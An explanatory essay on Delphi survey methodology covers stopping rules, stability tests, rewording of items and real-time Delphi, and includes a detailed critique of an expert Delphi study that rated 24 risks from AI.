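In *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed?*, Abu El Kheir-Mataria, El-Fawal and Chun (2023) asked 30 experts to rate 72 statements on a seven-point scale. All the statements appeared in all three rounds. In the last round, only one expert changed any scores. The researchers took this to mean that the experts were confident in their scores, "signaling that the panel members had reached consensus".

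The study's consensus rule required a standard deviation of no more than 1.35, and the panel did not meet it on 15 of the statements. The experts disagreed most about whether vaccine manufacturers' interests were at stake in decisions about the vaccine (standard deviation 1.9). If nearly all of them were keeping their scores from round to round, these disagreements were stable. The team was probably right to stop, since a fourth round would have changed little, but the reason it gave was wrong.

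The experts may not have been especially confident either. They were looking at the same 72 statements for the third time, along with the previous round's averages and standard deviations, and the easiest response was to leave every score unchanged.

### Four stopping rules

| Stopping rule | The team stops when |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | the panel has completed *R* rounds, with *R* set in advance |
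| Consensus on all or most items | agreed items ÷ all items reaches a chosen share, such as 100% or 80% |
| Change in the coefficient of variation (CV) | the CV, which is the standard deviation ÷ the mean, has changed by less than a chosen limit since the last round |
| Test of change | a statistical test finds no significant difference between the last two rounds |

In the review by Schifano and Niederberger, 30% of the studies stopped after a preset number of rounds, 23% when the panel reached consensus and 9% when its answers were stable. Some studies used more than one of these criteria, and 46% gave no clear criterion. Most studies (54%) ran three rounds, and 36% ran two. The reviewers knew of no research on how the stopping rule or the number of rounds affects the result.

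A fixed number of rounds lets panellists know how much time they are committing. Schifano and Niederberger recommend at most three, and *Reporting Guideline for Therapeutic Immersive Virtual Reality Interventions* says that two or three are usually enough in a modified Delphi. But two rounds give the team only one set of changes, so it can't tell whether the ratings have settled or are still changing.

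A rule of stopping at consensus has a different weakness, because a panel can meet it before anyone has reconsidered a rating. In *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* (Chapman, Bennett and Rohlf, 2025), experts first suggested solutions in answer to open questions, then rated 39 of them in round two. The team cancelled the remaining rounds because the panel had reached consensus, so the experts rated each solution once and never had a chance to revise a rating after seeing the group's.

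Some teams stop when their leaders think they have learned enough. The chairs of Fleseriu and colleagues' Cushing syndrome study ended it after two rounds because they judged that more would add little. The panel reached consensus on 14 of 31 questions in round one. Round two had 25 questions, many of them reworded or new, and the panel reached consensus on 11. The rate of consensus was about 45% in both rounds, so it doesn't show that the panel had run out of things it could agree on.

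### The change in the coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by their mean. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, advise teams to stop asking about an item when its CV hardly changes between rounds, but they don't specify how small the change must be. Putman, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Initial validity and reliability testing of the SGBA-5*, set the limit at 0.15. They asked 14 Canadian health researchers whether five survey questions were valid measures of sex and gender. After three rounds, 93% endorsed the question about biological sex, but only 50% to 64% endorsed each of the four about gender, short of the required 75%. The team stopped there and reported a stable lack of agreement on those four questions, which is more informative than holding more rounds until enough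 panellists changed their answers under pressure to agree.

A limit of 0.15 is generous, though. If ratings on a five-point scale have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the CV is 0.25. The standard deviation could fall to just above 0.4 in the next round, a large convergence, and the item would still count as stable.

The CV can also fail to reflect a change in the panel's opinion. For the falling item, it goes from 0.06 to 0.08, a change far below the limit, although every panellist has moved. If the team had numbered the scale the other way, with 1 for the strongest agreement, the same opinions would give a CV of 0.36 in round one and 0.18 in round two, and the item would count as unstable. The standard deviations are the same under both numberings but the means differ, so the result depends on which end of the scale is numbered 1, which is hard to defend.

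### Dajani, Sincoff and Talley's test

The idea of stopping on stability goes back to the 1970s. In 1975, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer suggested that Delphi teams compare rounds for stability. Dajani, Sincoff and Talley developed the idea in a 1979 article, where they defined stability as the consistency of answers between successive rounds. They argued that a team should establish stability first and only then ask how far the panel agrees. They proposed testing it with a chi-square test:

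χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The expected counts are those the team would see if the answers had the same distribution in both rounds. If χ² is small, the team concludes that the answers are stable.

Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, object that the chi-square test checks whether answers are independent of the round, not whether they are stable. Suppose 8 of 20 panellists agree with an item in round one and 14 in round two, because six switched to agreement and nobody switched back. The chi-square statistic is 3.64, just under the usual cut-off of 3.84, so the item passes as stable. But the test assumes that the 40 answers came from 40 different people. Between two separate groups of 20, a difference of this size could well be chance. Here the same 20 people answered twice, and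 all six who changed their answer moved to agreement.

McNemar's test is designed for repeated yes-or-no answers and uses only the people who changed:

χ² = (switches to agreement − switches to disagreement)² ÷ all switches

In the example this is 6² ÷ 6 = 6, well above 3.84, so the panel's opinion has shifted. For longer scales, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also compare each person's two ratings. Kalaian and Kasim list all three tests but advise against testing the F-ratio of the two rounds' variances, because that too requires independent samples. Putman and colleagues were still using a chi-square test for stability in 2025.

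Even a suitable test can miss a lot of change. If ten people switch to agreement and ten switch away from it, McNemar's test gives 0, the same as if all 20 had kept their answers. Kalaian and Kasim illustrate the paired t-test with 11 invented panellists. Ten of them change their rating, three by as much as three points on a five-point scale, and the mean rises from 2.73 to 3.55. Because the test isn't significant (p = 0.18), they conclude that there is "little change" and that the team should remove the item. But the result means only that the test couldn't rule out chance. Significant results are rarer in small panels, so under this rule an item is more likely to pass as stable when fewer people rate it.

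Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, reviewed how researchers had measured consensus and stability since the 1960s. The review identified 15 types of measure and found that researchers had made mistakes in the tests or in their premises. Kalaian and Kasim's article from the same year contains a mistake of this kind in its example of using Spearman's rank correlation to measure stability. It puts differences between ratings into a formula that needs differences between ranks, which gives 0.77 instead of about 0.63.

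Holey and colleagues instead used weighted kappa, which measures how closely each person's answers match from one round to the next and counts large changes more heavily than small ones. In their study, twelve students ranked eight statements about teamwork by importance over three rounds. The researchers report a trend towards stability, but kappa rose for only five of the eight statements, which could easily be chance.

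For most teams, a simple count would be more useful than any of these statistics. They could report how many panellists changed their rating of each item, in which direction and by how much. People change some ratings even without feedback, as the knee patients did, so zero is the wrong baseline for comparison.

### Dropping the items that pass

Teams often remove an item once the panel has agreed on it, which keeps later questionnaires short. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, the median last round had 24 items, about half as many as the median closed first round. But they point out that once a team removes an item, it can't check whether the ratings for that item are stable.

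If the team accepts each item as soon as it passes, only the items that fail are rated again. Suppose support for an item is just below the threshold, so that it has a 40% chance of passing in any one round. Over three rounds, its chance of being accepted is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This assumes that the rounds are independent. Real panellists mostly repeat their earlier ratings, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour acceptance.

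One statement that Holey and colleagues tested shows how this could happen. Agreement was 58% in round one, 70% in round two and 59% in round three. A team that dropped items once they reached 70% agreement would have accepted the statement after round two and missed the later fall. Seven people agreed in both of the last two rounds, but the percentage fell because two students who had missed round two returned and disagreed.

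A team could require an item to pass in two successive rounds, or at least ask again about a random sample of the agreed items. Both options make the questionnaire longer, but sampling adds fewer questions, so it may be more realistic for long lists.

### Rewording the items that nearly pass

Copson, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *Expert UK consensus on the definition of high risk of recurrence*, asked breast cancer specialists which patients have a high risk that the cancer will return after surgery. The first round had 29 respondents, the second 24 and the third 22, and consensus required 70% agreement. The team dropped statements that reached consensus or had less than 60% agreement. It restated or rephrased the rest "with a view to building consensus", for example by adding context or removing answer options that fewer than 15% had chosen.

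Added context can clear up a misunderstanding, but removing options can produce consensus without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 20 specialists choose the age below which a patient is at high risk. Five say 35, thirteen say 40 and two say 45, so 40 leads with 65%. The team then removes 45, which only 10% chose. The two specialists who chose it now pick 40 as the nearest option, which brings 40 to 75% and gives the panel consensus, even though both would still answer 45 if they could.

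A team that rewords an item also loses the comparison between rounds. A rise from 65% to 75% could come from persuasion or from the new wording, as with the Dutch emergency physicians and the plastic surgeon. Putman and colleagues also adjusted wording between rounds, which makes their measure of stability harder to interpret. The safest approach is to treat a reworded item as a new one and publish both versions with their ratings.

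Another round can reverse a majority. In round one, 59% of the breast cancer panel said that doctors should use *BRCA1/2* status (whether a patient carries certain inherited mutations) to define high risk. This was just below the team's 60% threshold for restating an item, but the team restated it anyway because the result was close to consensus. In round two, 74% said no. Dropouts alone can't explain the reversal. If all 29 respondents answered in round one, 17 said yes and 12 said no, so at least five people must have switched from yes to no. The published account doesn't explain why. Since 74% counted as consensus, the team didn't ask a third time, and nobody knows whether the new majority would have lasted.

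The team did ask again about one item that had passed. In round one, the panel agreed that doctors should use biomarkers, but the comments suggested some people had misunderstood the question. The panel agreed again in round two, with 88% in favour. Few teams seem to make this check, although misunderstandings can affect agreed items as easily as disputed ones.

### Stopping when the result is welcome

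A team without a stopping rule can look at the results after every round and stop when it likes them. Suppose it hopes the panel will recommend a treatment, and the threshold is 75% support. It can stop if support is at 76% but hold another round if support is at 74%. This can bias the result even if the team is honest, because there are always respectable reasons to stop (the panellists are tired) and to go on (the panel is close to agreement).

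This bias is the best argument for fixing the number of rounds in advance, although that rule is crude. A stability rule also protects against the bias, provided the team sets the measure and its limit before seeing any ratings. It seems better still to combine the two: the team could plan to stop when the ratings are stable or after three rounds, whichever comes first, and report which items were still changing at the end.

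### Delphi without rounds

Gordon and Pease introduced real-time Delphi in 2006 as a faster alternative. Panellists answer on a website that updates the group's results continuously. They can return and change their ratings as often as they like until the team closes the survey.

Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, compared a real-time survey with the usual multi-round procedure. They randomly assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to a three-round or a real-time survey about which outcomes to measure in trials of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in newborns. In the real-time version, participants rated an outcome, saw how each group had rated it, and could change their rating before moving on. The team recruited 17 people to that version first so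 that later participants would have ratings to see.

| | Three rounds | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 60 of 111 (54%) | 92 of 111 (83%) |
| Weeks open | 20 | 14 |
| Outcomes accepted | 50 of 92 | 65 of 92 |
| Outcomes rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Outcomes undecided | 30 | 21 |

The real-time survey retained more participants. In the other group, 85% completed the first round, so most of those who dropped out did so later, when they had to return twice.

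The two panels classified 25 of the 92 outcomes differently (the abstract gives 26). Neither panel accepted an outcome that the other rejected. In 23 of the 25 cases, the real-time panel was more favourable, either accepting an outcome that the other panel left undecided or leaving undecided one that the other rejected. Seeing high ratings for one outcome may have encouraged people to rate the next one highly, or the real-time panel may have included more generous raters. The trial had no second three-round panel to show how much two panels differ when they use the same method.

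Quirke and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the real-time survey produced better convergence. Across all ratings, the standard deviation fell less in the real-time survey (from 1.92 to 1.87) than in the three-round one (from 2.17 to 2.08). The large drop, from 2.07 to 1.68, appears only among the real-time ratings that people changed, which the researchers compared with all the three-round ratings, changed or not. *Management of plexiform neurofibromas in neurofibromatosis type 1*, an Italian consensus study from 2026, nevertheless lists better convergence among the advantages of real-time Delphi.

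The figures do support the team's other conclusion, that making everyone answer three times achieved little. The standard deviation fell by 0.09, which is small given that almost half the participants dropped out.

Members of a real-time panel also see different feedback. *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis* explains that the results on the screen include only the people who have answered so far. Someone who answers in the first week and never returns sees only a handful of ratings, while someone who answers in the last week sees almost the whole panel's. In Quirke's trial, participants left about nine in ten ratings unchanged. When they did change one, the first recruits moved roughly 80% of the way to the group's final average, and the last recruits moved all the way.

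If a Delphi survey has no rounds, the team has no successive sets of ratings to compare for stability, and in practice it closes the survey on a set date. The team could save a copy of all the ratings each week and check whether the results were still changing in the last few weeks. It would also need to count how many early participants had come back, because a rating can look stable when the participant has never logged in again.

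## A full case: 272 experts rate 24 risks from AI

A large study of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) shows how these design choices combine. A team led by Alexander Saeri, a researcher at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 risks could do by 2030, who was most vulnerable, and who was responsible for dealing with it. The team released the results in June 2026, in a paper with 14 supplementary files and on an MIT web page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

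The list of risks came from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT project that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 categories, such as fraud and scams, environmental harm, and AI possessing dangerous capabilities. (One supplementary file says 43 frameworks, apparently the number covered when the team designed the study.) The team calls its work simply a Delphi study, so Schifano and Niederberger would have counted it as classic. It is modified in the sense used here, because the first round presented finished items drawn from the literature.

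The team also supplied a list of seven kinds of actor. One panellist thought it left out people directly affected by an AI system's decision, such as someone whose loan application the system rejects. The list included "affected stakeholders", but the definition on the screen covered only those "indirectly affected". The paper describes no procedure for changing an item or a definition between rounds.

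### The panel and its workload

Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Saeri's team invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The team concedes that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts.

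Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 for governments and 9 for leading AI companies. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governments and other rule-makers, so few panellists came from the groups it held most responsible. Those few might have rated their own groups just as responsible, but the paper doesn't break down the results by employer.

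Panellists chose their own areas of expertise and rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for those. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 of the 272 experts for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

On average, each panellist claimed expertise in 8.4 of the 24 risks. Each risk required 28 ratings on a five-point scale and two probability distributions, so a typical panellist who answered everything gave about 236 ratings and 17 distributions. With that many questions, satisficing (giving a good-enough answer instead of a carefully considered one) seems likely.

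The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 panellists (79%) completed all three. Between rounds they saw the anonymised comments and histograms of the group's answers. The published example of feedback on severity also has an AI-written summary above the comments. One panellist quoted the summary's sentence that some experts thought AI lacked true goals, and argued against it.

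### Two kinds of answer

Panellists used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how responsible each actor was for addressing it. They could also answer "don't know".

The team defined responsibility as an actor's obligation, capability and causal influence, so a single rating covered three different things. One panellist rated governance actors (those who make or enforce rules for AI) as minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for crimes. Someone else could accept that argument and still give governance actors a 5, because only governments can pass laws against fraud. The team acknowledges that it didn't separate who could act from who should.

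To rate severity, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels. Someone might put 10 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 35 on substantial, 20 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, with no additional measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

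### The main results

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five include the highest figures that the team discusses:

| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
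| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | 17% | 9% |

For dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and misalignment, the business-as-usual figure is the mitigated figure plus the published reduction, so it could be off by a point because of rounding. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, and "misalignment" means AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

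Panellists gave lower severity estimates with mitigations for all 24 risks, but this is weak evidence that mitigations work. The same panellists rated the risks with and without mitigations, and hardly anyone would answer that cost-effective efforts to reduce a risk make it worse. The team described these efforts briefly and acknowledges that panellists may have imagined different policies. One panellist wondered how much of a typical shift of 5 or 10 points came from a preference for round numbers.

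The team warns against combining the 18 risks into an overall chance of at least one catastrophe, because the panel never estimated that probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the catastrophes were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the overall chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

The categories also overlap. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Panellists differed in how they treated this overlap. One gave a 40% probability to catastrophic harm from governance failure because it leads to other harms, such as the spread of autonomous weapons. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability of harm because its consequences belonged under other risks. The same imagined disaster could therefore raise the figures for several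 risks or for only one.

The experts rated the public and AI users as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, with medians of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. For responsibility, governance actors and developers of general-purpose AI also had medians of 4 or 5. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

All 272 experts also named the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of them. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The team suggests that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture.

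### An average without a consensus

The team applied no consensus rule to severity. It argued that making panellists choose a single level would have hidden their uncertainty, which is right. It also argued that the usual thresholds don't suit distributions, but this is weaker because a threshold can be applied to one part of a distribution. For example, a team could require the probabilities that panellists gave to catastrophic harm to have an IQR of no more than 10 percentage points.

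The panel would probably have failed that test on the most alarming risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the mean was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. If all 84 panellists with expertise answered, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 29 points for power centralisation.

Probabilities can't go below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests many low answers and a few very high ones. For instance, if three quarters of the panel said 4% and one quarter said 72%, the mean would be 21% and the standard deviation about 29 points, even though nobody's estimate was close to 21%. The real answers were surely less tidy, but the team reports that experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was. "At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks" refers to averages, which a few very high estimates can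 raise a lot.

The team ranks the risks by another average, which scores the levels of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weights each score by its probability. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. But substantial harm means up to 99 casualties, while catastrophic harm can mean more than a million deaths. The average again treats the steps between ordinal ratings as equal, and here they are obviously unequal.

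Which risks rank highest depends on the measure. The experts gave misalignment a higher probability of catastrophe than false information (17% against 13%), but of the two, only false information is among the five most severe risks by mean score.

### What counted as catastrophic

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, and any one of them could make an outcome catastrophic. MIT's examples include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A panellist could therefore give catastrophe a 20% probability while expecting hardly any deaths. The numbers don't show which kind of harm the panellists had in mind.

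The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold for deaths. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and one panellist wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. Anyone who believes this should put nearly all their points on catastrophic harm, whereas someone picturing a single disaster might put only 2 there. Some of the very high estimates may reflect this difference in interpretation rather than greater pessimism.

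Panellists also asked whether to count gains against losses. One pointed out that if a million programmers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI.

The scale had no level for financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ended, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" began. The team created this gap when it raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, which pilot testers had found too low. One panellist asked where to put losses in the gap, and others must have had to guess. The team replies that a sixth level would have made the task harder without adding much precision, but the team could have closed the gap without a new level by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

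One of the 24 risks, "AI welfare and rights", didn't fit the scale. It concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but all ten kinds of harm were about people, their property or the environment. One panellist considered the suffering such systems might experience, while another considered the damage people might do by wrongly believing that AI can suffer. The team left this risk out of its main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. It still counts as one of the 24 in the headline results, including the finding that every risk has at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

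### Testing the consensus rule

The team did apply a consensus rule to the five-point ratings, but it published three versions of it:

| Where the rule appears | Ratings within one point of the median | Ratings on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Methods section | At least 90% | More than 60% |
| Supplement on design decisions | At least 90% | More than 50% |
| Captions of the figures | At least 90% | No condition |

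The captions may only abbreviate the rule, so it isn't clear which version determined the consensus marks in the figures, and the choice could make a large difference. Suppose 45% of panellists rate an actor's vulnerability 2, 10% rate it 3 and 45% rate it 4. The median is 3 and every rating is within one point of it. Under the captions' version, this counts as consensus that the actor is moderately vulnerable, even though only 10% of panellists gave that rating. There is no consensus under the other two versions.

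Saeri's team found consensus on 81% of the actor-and-risk pairs with a median vulnerability of 5, the top of the scale, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3, the middle. The team concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. It also called its consensus threshold conservative and said that items meeting it reflect genuine agreement.

The rule may explain part of this pattern. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the ratings are 5s, which is already most of the 60% that must fall on the median. It is practically all of the share needed under the version that requires more than 50%. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee such a share, as the example with 10% shows.

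The end of the scale also hides disagreement. Suppose 20 panellists rate two actors, and each thinks the second is two steps more vulnerable than the first. Anyone who gave the first actor a 4 or a 5 would need a 6 or a 7 for the second, but has to settle for a 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Within one point of the median | On the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First actor | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
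| Second actor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 90% | 70% |

The panellists disagree equally about the two actors, but their ratings of the second count as consensus under all three versions of the rule and their ratings of the first under none. Experts may really agree more about extreme cases, and the gap between 81% and 14% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the published percentages.

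### What changed between the rounds

The supplementary files don't compare ratings from one round to the next, so readers can't tell whether the panel converged or whether the second and third rounds changed the results. The team considered a stability criterion but rejected it because it would be harder to report and interpret.

The published comments show that some panellists reconsidered their ratings. One changed their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from minimal to high after reading the other comments. Another still held that everyone is at least highly vulnerable to false information, but acknowledged that this might not be the consensus. The team chose these excerpts for their clarity and variety, so they can't show how common such changes were.

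Two details suggest that panellists may have changed their answers little. The later questionnaires came with each panellist's earlier answers filled in, which reduced the work but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. The supplement labels its example of severity feedback as coming from round three only, whereas the vulnerability feedback is from rounds two and three, so panellists may have had just one chance to revise their severity estimates.

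The final results seem to include the earlier ratings of the 58 people who didn't complete all three rounds, because the sample sizes in the paper, from 34 to 163, match the numbers of the original 272 who claimed expertise in each risk. This would keep dropout from creating a false consensus, but some of the ratings would come from people who never saw all the feedback.

### Panellists as authors

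The paper has 188 authors, many of whom were on the panel. Khodyakov and colleagues suggest co-authorship as an incentive, and it may have helped keep 79% of the panel to the end. It also lets readers see who many of the experts were.

The drawback is that the authors also put their names to a call for measures such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, although the panel never rated any specific measure. The team lists the lack of such ratings among the study's limits. A reader who sees 188 names could easily mistake the recommendations for a result of the Delphi process.

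Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. According to MIT, the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two authors work for the bank, and the paper doesn't say whether they were also panellists. Nothing suggests the bank's involvement affected the results, though finance was one of the sectors the panel voted on.

### Replies and reactions

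Saeri's team accepts that its panellists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, but says it needed their technical knowledge to tell 24 risks apart. It describes their estimates as consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, because an estimate of 20% would meet it if the forecasters said 2%. Another expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), though probably under a stricter definition of catastrophe.

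The researchers also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They cite two frameworks, one of which is a guideline on dam safety. MIT Sloan goes further in a heading that places the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Applying such a threshold assumes that the mean of widely differing opinions is a usable estimate of the danger, and it treats a $100 billion loss from fraud the same as a disaster that kills a million people.

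Published criticism has been sparse. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on an online forum, where a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of harm and not only AI. The reader suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. The study did not collect the same probabilities without AI, so its results can't settle the question.

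Some press reports dropped the conditions attached to the figures. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". It left out that financial losses and damage to democracy or privacy could also count as catastrophic. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) turned the average probability into a share of the panel, saying that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The panel had estimated how much harm such capabilities might do, and the paper does not report how many panellists expect AI to develop them.

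## Does reaching agreement make a panel more accurate?

The AI risk study collected probabilities of catastrophe before 2030 and ratings of who is responsible for each risk. Researchers will eventually be able to compare the probabilities with what happened, but they will never be able to test the ratings this way. Even if a Delphi process improves both, researchers can directly measure the improvement only in the probabilities.

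### What "valid" can mean

An estimate of a quantity, such as the number of stroke patients a hospital admitted last year, is valid to the extent that it is close to the true number. One outcome isn't enough to judge a probability. If a panel gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the panel may have been exactly right. Researchers have to collect many such forecasts and check whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

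A recommendation is harder to check, because a trial can test its factual part but not the value judgment in it. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, suggested treating a value judgment as if it had a correct answer that the group was trying to estimate. If so, the ratings shouldn't spread evenly across the scale or pile up at both ends. They should move closer together after feedback, and two similar panels should reach similar judgments. Ratings that fail these tests probably have little substance. Passing is much weaker evidence that they have any, because people also move towards invented medians when shown them as feedback, and two panels from one profession can share a prejudice.

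Some tasks used to test accuracy have an official answer that may itself be wrong. In one experiment, groups had to say what equipment a crew stranded on the Moon would need, and the Delphi groups came closest to the official solution, which NASA's experts had supplied. *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (Häder, 1996) reports an objection from Woudenberg, who reviewed the Delphi research in 1991, that this solution may not be right. The experiment may therefore have shown only that Delphi groups agree with NASA's experts.

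### Why repeated rounds might help

Suppose each panellist's error has two parts, a shared error *b* that is the same for everyone and an independent error with standard deviation σ. The typical (root mean square) error of the average of *n* estimates is then:

typical error = √(b² + σ² ÷ n)

If panellists share no error and their individual errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 200 patients, one panellist is typically wrong by 200 and the average of 16 panellists by 50. If they all rely on an old report whose figure is 100 too low, the average of 16 is typically wrong by 112, and adding panellists cannot bring that below 100. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, add that the apparent consensus may make people more confident in the biased answer.

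A team can average its panel's answers after one round, so another round improves the result only if people revise towards the correct answer. The usual argument is that panellists who know little change their answers more than those who know a lot, which pulls the group towards the better-informed. The table shows one invented panel where this works and one where it doesn't. The correct answer is 600, the number of patients the hospital admitted.

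| Panel | Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some know the answer | One | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 | 580 | 600 | 620 | 450 | 300 |
| | Two | 350 | 450 | 500 | 560 | 580 | 600 | 620 | 560 | 150 |
| Most share an error | One | 350 | 380 | 390 | 400 | 410 | 430 | 600 | 400 | 50 |
| | Two | 380 | 390 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 410 | 450 | 400 | 20 |

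In the first panel, E, F and G work at the hospital and keep their answers. The others read F's comment about the ward's records and raise their own answers. The median improves only because C and D end up above the old median of 450. If A, B and C had moved to 450, the panel would have looked more united, but its median would not have changed.

In the second panel, six people remember a figure from before the hospital took over a neighbouring hospital. G knows the current figure but gives way to the majority. The panel ends up in close agreement but is wrong by 200 patients. A reader who saw only the IQRs would trust this panel more than the first, whose median is wrong by 40.

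### Dalkey's almanac questions

In 1968, Dalkey and several colleagues at RAND tested how often rounds help. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them. In the main comparison, eleven groups each answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again.

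The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. So when the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. That is better than chance (p < 0.01), but the typical improvement was small.

The students who kept their answers were generally more accurate in round one than those who changed them, and the argument for repeated rounds depends on this. But how far students moved depended much more on how far their first answer was from the group's median than on how far it was from the truth.

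Agreement was also a better sign of accuracy before feedback than after it. In round one, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average. Among the questions on which students rated their own competence highest, the median was off by a factor of about 1.15 where the spread was smallest and almost 5 where it was largest. After feedback, the spread shrank more than the error did, and Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". Even in round one, the correlation between spread and error on individual questions was only 0.26, so a narrow spread on a single question is weak evidence that the median is accurate.

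Whether the feedback caused the improvement is less clear. Two groups answered twice without feedback. One improved on 9 questions and got worse on 9, and the other improved on 4 and got worse on 7. A comparison group that received feedback improved on 8 and got worse on 5. Dalkey took this as evidence that rethinking alone doesn't help, but with 20 questions per group the difference could easily be chance. When the first two groups later received feedback, one improved on 9 questions and got worse on 5, and the other improved on 6 and got worse on 6.

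More rounds didn't reliably improve accuracy. In an experiment with four rounds, the answers were most accurate in round two and then got worse. Showing students one another's reasons made no clear difference, but students guessing about telephones in Africa have fewer useful reasons to share than specialists discussing a treatment.

### Later experiments and reviews

Häder describes two similar tests in Germany, in which 20 and 32 people estimated the results of a population survey over three rounds. The error shrank for 37 of the 58 estimates and grew for 21, much like Dalkey's result. For 12 of the 58, the true value lay outside the range of the panel's final answers.

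Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from such experiments. Woudenberg compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgments, using 14 studies by Häder's count, and found no evidence that it was more accurate. The skill of the group's leader, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions seemed to matter more than the method. Woudenberg also attributed the consensus in Delphi panels mainly to pressure to conform.

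Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, were more favourable. They counted which method had been more accurate in each study:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Other method better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of individual answers | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Unstructured group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. This makes the two reviews easier to reconcile, since some structure may help even if Delphi isn't the best kind. The comparison with plain averaging is the most relevant for a team deciding whether to hold a second round, and there Delphi was clearly ahead, 12 to 2. But this count weights small and large advantages equally, so it can't show whether the gain is worth several more weeks of work.

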